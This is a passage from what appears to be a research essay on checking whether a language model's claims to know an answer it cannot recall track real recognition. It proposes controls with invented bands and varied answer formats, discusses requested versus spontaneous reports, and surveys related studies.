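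The model may only be imitating people who say they know an answer but can't recall it. To check, the tester can ask about the bassist of an invented band, where the model has nothing to recognise. If the model claims to know that answer as often as it does for obscure real bands, its claims don't depend on what it has stored. The tester can also ask for the judgement in different formats, such as a casual remark and a number from 0 to 100. If claims are common in one format and rare in the other while recognition stays the same, the format accounts for much of what the model writes.

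### Reports that nobody asked for

This test covers only claims the model makes when asked. A spontaneous "I know this but can't recall it" may come about differently, so a good result for requested claims may not extend to it. To test spontaneous reports, a researcher would have to collect failures in which the model volunteered the claim, match each with a failure on a similar question where it didn't, and give the model the recognition test on both questions.

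No published study appears to have asked models to predict which answers they would recognise and then tested whether they did, though one may exist. Fu and colleagues collected judgements but checked them against the model's own answers. Calderon and colleagues tested recognition but didn't ask the models for predictions.

Part of the reason may be that spontaneous claims are rare. If they were as rare as answer thrashing, which Anthropic estimates occurs in about 0.01 percent of training transcripts, a researcher would need about 400,000 transcripts to find 40. Prompts that invite the model to comment on its own memory would produce more claims, but the prompt would again be a possible cause.
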